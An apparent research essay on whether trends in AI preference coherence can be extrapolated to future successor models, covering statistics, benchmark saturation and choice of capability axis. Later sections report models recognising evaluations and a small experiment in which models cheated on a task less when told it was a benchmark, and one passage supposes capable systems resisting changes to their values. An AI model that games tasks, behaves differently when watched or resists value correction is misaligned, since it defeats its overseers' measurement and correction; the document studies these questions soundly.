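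Utility convergence compares models with each other, not with people, so it doesn't measure q. Llama 3.1 8B's 73.2% agreement with the citizen assembly is also limited evidence, because language models played the citizens. A better test would compare models' preferences with those of real people on questions where people's views had changed after long reflection. Those revised views might be closer to the values people would want a successor to have.

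Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that current training will probably give AIs complicated and somewhat distorted values, while thoughtful humans would largely converge after reflection. He also expects AIs to care about causing particular outcomes rather than about their own experiences. The results on tedious and creative work are slight evidence against that expectation because they concern what a model spends its time doing, though they don't show that it experiences anything.

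Coherence came up only indirectly, when one commenter doubted that advanced AI would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and expected its conflicting drives to lead to strange values. Rising coherence would weaken the doubt about the axioms but not the expectation of strange values, because strange values can be perfectly coherent.

Coherence could matter for another reason to people who think satisfying preferences is good in itself. Barnett notes that, on this view, it makes little difference whether an AI's preferences resemble ours, as long as its interests count morally and its preferences are satisfied. But an agent whose preferences form a cycle has no favourite among the options in that cycle, so it's unclear what would satisfy the agent. More coherent preferences would make this clearer, whatever their content.

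Barnett replied to Shah that human values also change from one generation to the next. Utilitarianism, for instance, barely existed 500 years ago. Shah answered that he expects future people's values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them. Training AI on human writing narrows that difference in background, but AI generations could also follow one another much faster than human ones. If each generation kept 90% of the previous one's values and never recovered the rest, only about 35% of the original values would remain after ten generations. If more capable systems helped to train their successors and objected to changes in their values, they might try to slow this loss, even for values that people would rather they gave up.

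## How far can a trend over a few model generations be extended?

The main evidence that preference coherence rises with capability comes from two studies of about 20 models each, nearly all released within three years. A default successor might come many generations later. Predicting its coherence would then mean extending a curve far past the last measurement, which is risky even when the curve fits well.

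### Fewer observations than models

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Squaring this gives about 0.45, so capability accounts for about 45% of the variation in that logarithm between their models. Some of the remaining 55% is chance, and the rest presumably reflects differences in training, including whether a model reasons before it answers. A trend line can't predict the peculiarities of a future model.

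The 95% interval of −0.86 to −0.32 is calculated as if the 20 models were independent, but they come from only ten developers. In the extreme case, where each developer's additional models add no information beyond its first, the study effectively has ten observations and the interval widens to −0.91 to −0.07, which barely excludes zero. The correct interval is probably between these two.

A single model family can affect a trend considerably. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of tedium aversion, leaving out one family at a time, the trend was weakest without Google's Gemini models, with a correlation of 0.49 (p = 0.05). The same check is worth making for any coherence trend.

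Small samples can also make a relationship look tighter than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and used it to predict how long a task AI agents can complete. The scale explained 85% of the variation in task length. A single mathematics benchmark explained 97%, but only about ten models had both scores, and they warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so few points.

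### Two curves through the same points

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the cycle rate falls from 10% to 1% as a capability index rises from 10 to 50. A log-linear curve, which cuts the rate by a factor of ten for every 40 points on the index, passes through both points:

c(x) = 10% × 10^(−(x − 10)/40)

So does a curve that falls faster at first and then levels off at 0.8%:

c(x) = 0.8% + 9.2% × 46^(−(x − 10)/40)

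Here x is the index and c(x) is the cycle rate.

| Capability index | Log-linear curve | Curve with a 0.8% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 70 | 0.32% | 0.83% |
| 90 | 0.10% | 0.80% |
| 130 | 0.01% | 0.80% |

A floor like this could come from real ties, because forced choices among three tied options form a cycle a quarter of the time. If 3.2% of all sets of three options are tied, the cycle rate can't fall below 0.8%, however capable the model becomes.

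The curves differ by a factor of 80 at an index of 130 but by only about one percentage point at 30, near where the gap within the data is widest. Suppose 20 models are spread evenly between 10 and 50, with as much scatter as a correlation of −0.67 implies. A typical model's rate would then be about double or half the rate on the line, so anything from 1.5% to 7% would be unremarkable at 30. Telling the curves apart with reasonable confidence would take 15 to 20 independent models at an index of 30.

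The usual error bars don't reveal the problem. For a straight line fitted to n points, the uncertainty in a prediction for a new model at x₀ is proportional to

s √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter around the line, x̄ is the average index of the models already measured, and the xᵢ are their individual scores. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the data. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval for the log-linear prediction at 130 runs from roughly 0.0003% to 0.4%. That is more than a thousandfold range, yet it still leaves out 0.8%, because the formula assumes that the log-linear curve is the right one. If the 20 models carry only as much information as ten, the upper end rises above 1%, and the data no longer rule out a complete halt after 50.

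A known mechanism would help in choosing between the curves, but the theories of why coherence might grow don't specify a rate or a limit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, describes the same difficulty with capability in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It decided against fitting an S-shaped curve to its results because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimated ceilings.

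### When a measure runs out of room

Even if the cycle rate kept falling, the test might become too small to detect the decline. At a true cycle rate of 0.01%, the 2,400 sets of three questions that Wang and colleagues used would produce 0.24 cycles per model on average, and about four in five models would show none. About one in eleven models with a true rate of 0.1% would also show none. A count of zero therefore can't distinguish the two rates well, and it can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale. Researchers would need 100,000 sets to find around ten cycles at a rate of 0.01%.

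Capability benchmarks have the same problem at the top of the scale. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 already scored 90.2% in 2025.

Ho and colleagues use a formula that shows how scores flatten:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. With α = 1, a model that improves from one unit below the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it goes from 27% to 73%. A model that starts three units above and improves by the same two units goes only from 95% to 99%. If coherence kept rising steadily with C, a plot of coherence against benchmark score would rise sharply as the score approached 100%.

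Combining many benchmarks postpones this problem, as long as people keep adding harder ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

### How other AI trends have held up

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has the best record. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported that loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and computing budgets grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. DeepMind researchers revised the best balance between model size and data in 2022, but loss remained predictable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 described a forecast of that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve was

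L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is now compute and OpenAI fitted a, b and c to the smaller models. The constant c is a floor, so the forecasters allowed for levelling off from the start.

They also had advantages that nobody studying preference coherence has had yet. They trained the smaller models with the same methods, chose the amount of compute themselves, and measured loss precisely on a large amount of text. These conditions made it reasonable to extrapolate ten-thousandfold, but they don't hold for 20 finished products from ten companies.

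Even loss is less predictable when plotted against time rather than compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models released since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it previously did in five years. A forecast made in January by extending the earlier trend would have been badly wrong by the summer, even though the relationship between loss and compute may not have changed.

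Trends in task performance have been less reliable than trends in loss. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize gave awards to 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tested all 11 on a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest. Performance still got worse with scale on only four tasks, and on six it had started to improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. It also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the shape of the trend. Cycle rates and utility fit are more like these task scores than like loss.

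The best-known current forecast concerns a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growing 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 36 and the faster one by 1,000.

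In early 2026, forecasters raised their estimates of how fast AI time horizons were growing. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra says she predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra then guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months in one case and 4.5 in the other. Partly for this reason, one author moved a forecast of automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

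By May, the trend had passed 16 hours, the longest horizon METR said its tasks could reliably measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

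Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend greatly overstates what AI does in practice. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times what Google measured. Part of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR says agents do worse on messier ones. The forecasts have therefore been too low for the benchmark but, if Naam is right, too high for the work it is meant to represent. Extrapolating a coherence trend could go wrong in the same two ways, since one-letter answers are used as a proxy for the preferences that would guide a successor's actions.

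### What should the horizontal axis be?

An extrapolation needs an axis that means the same thing for future models as for past ones. Size and compute are easy to define, and developers know them before training begins. But Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds, from the same article, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Future models may therefore differ from today's more in training methods than in size, and a curve plotted against size would miss most of the change.

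Pretraining loss includes some algorithmic progress but leaves out later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and behave as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
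|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but very different capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1 and o3. Loss doesn't capture the effects of later training, which is a serious omission when studying preferences because developers use that training to shape how an assistant chooses.

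A capability index covers both stages, but its units are partly a matter of convention. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. In the invented example, suppose that a second index ranks every model in the same order but gives the values 10, 20 and 50 to models that scored 10, 30 and 50. The log-linear curve now bends, with half of the logarithmic decline in the first ten points and half in the next 30. Neither index is wrong, but extending the recent slope would give a different forecast on each. Any relabelling that keeps the models in order preserves the claim that more capable models have fewer cycles, but not a prediction for an index of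 130.

A single number also doesn't show how a model became capable. Suppose that reinforcement learning caused the whole fall in cycles and better pretraining contributed nothing. Coherence would still track the index closely as long as both improved together. But if the next ten points came entirely from better pretraining data, the index would rise and the cycle rate would stay the same. This is plausible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. In these experiments, which were tiny by current standards, better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. New data can also change what a model learns to prefer, as well as how capable it is.

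Release date avoids some of these problems and suits questions such as how coherent the models of 2030 will be. But it doesn't explain why coherence changes, and the loss record shows that a trend over time can change suddenly. It's sensible to fit the trend against several axes and treat the spread between the forecasts as part of the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues checked that a correlation kept its sign on other measures, but that isn't enough, because two curves can slope the same way and still give very different forecasts far beyond the data.

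### Models that know they are being tested

Extrapolation also assumes that a test measures the same thing in every generation, which is doubtful if newer models recognise tests more often or respond to them differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November release, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the earlier model was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. Counting the times a model writes that it may be in a test would therefore underestimate how often it suspects it is in one.

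A small experiment by the LessWrong user peralice shows how much a model's response can change between neighbouring releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This sentence reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The experiment used one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative, but the difference between a 4-point fall and a 27-point fall is hard to attribute to chance.

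Preference tests may be especially vulnerable. Few users ask an assistant to choose between a kayak and a fall in global poverty by replying with only "A" or "B", so older models may also have been able to tell that they were in a test. What could change is how much this matters to their answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model produces cycles 1% of the time when it is acting as a test subject and 10% of the time otherwise. If it acts as a test subject in 20% of trials, the measured rate is

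0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

If a later model does so in 90% of trials, the rate falls to 1.9%. Coherence appears to have improved more than fourfold, although neither way of answering has changed. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if newer models treated obvious tests as meaningless and answered carelessly.

Researchers could estimate the effect by running the same comparisons with and without a sentence like peralice's, and by placing some of the choices inside ordinary work. If the cycle rate barely changes, the trend is easier to trust. If the difference between conditions grows from one generation to the next, the curve would at least partly reflect test-taking, and extending it would be a poor guide to a successor's behaviour in use. Having models carry out their choices, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the setting more like ordinary use but doesn't remove the problem.

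### Studies that would support a longer forecast

Following the example of the loss forecasts, researchers could start with one family of models and control how its members differ. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a network at different stages of training, and some research groups publish theirs. EleutherAI's Pythia series, from 2023, includes models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and has 154 checkpoints for each. Researchers could give a range of checkpoints the same post-training and measure how preference coherence changes as pretraining continues. They could then take one checkpoint and vary only the amount of reinforcement learning. Together, these experiments would separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, which a capability index combines.

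Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so the experiment would need several model families. The public series are also far less capable than the best current models, so a trend found in them would still need extrapolating. The companies with the strongest models could run a much better experiment with checkpoints they already have.

Registering forecasts before a model's release would guard against choosing the curve after seeing the results. The forecaster would fix the prompts, the measure, the axis, an interval and each rival curve's prediction in advance. In the invented example, the log-linear curve predicts 0.32% at an index of 70 and the curve with a floor predicts 0.83%, so about three independent models could distinguish them. At 90, one might almost be enough. Here, a few measurements just beyond the existing range would do more to distinguish the curves than a dozen extra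 models in the middle.

Because Cotra's forecast gave numbers, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, a single month of new results was enough to show that it was too low. Sarma and colleagues complain that AI forecasting has few resolved predictions for judging its methods, and for preference coherence there seem to be none. An easy first step would be to fit a curve to the existing data using only models that score below 40 on the index, then check how well it predicts the models above 40.

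Finally, the measure needs room to keep rising. One possibility is to count how many outcomes a model can compare before its choices contain a cycle. With n outcomes and a cycle rate of c, the expected number of three-way cycles is

c × n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

The expected number of cyclic triples in a list reaches one at 5 outcomes if 10% of triples are cyclic, at about 10 if 1% are, and at about 40 if 0.01% are. On the log-linear curve, this list length would rise from 5 to 40 by an index of 130, while on the curve with a floor it would stop at around 10. Forty outcomes make only 780 pairs, so the test would take little compute, but researchers would have to repeat it with many different lists because cycles that share a pair aren't independent.

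METR's experience shows that a scale with no upper limit in theory can still have one in practice. Its revised suite had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Preference tests are easier to extend, because researchers can make comparisons harder by choosing more closely matched options. Some pairs will eventually be real ties, so the tests would also have to let the model report no preference.
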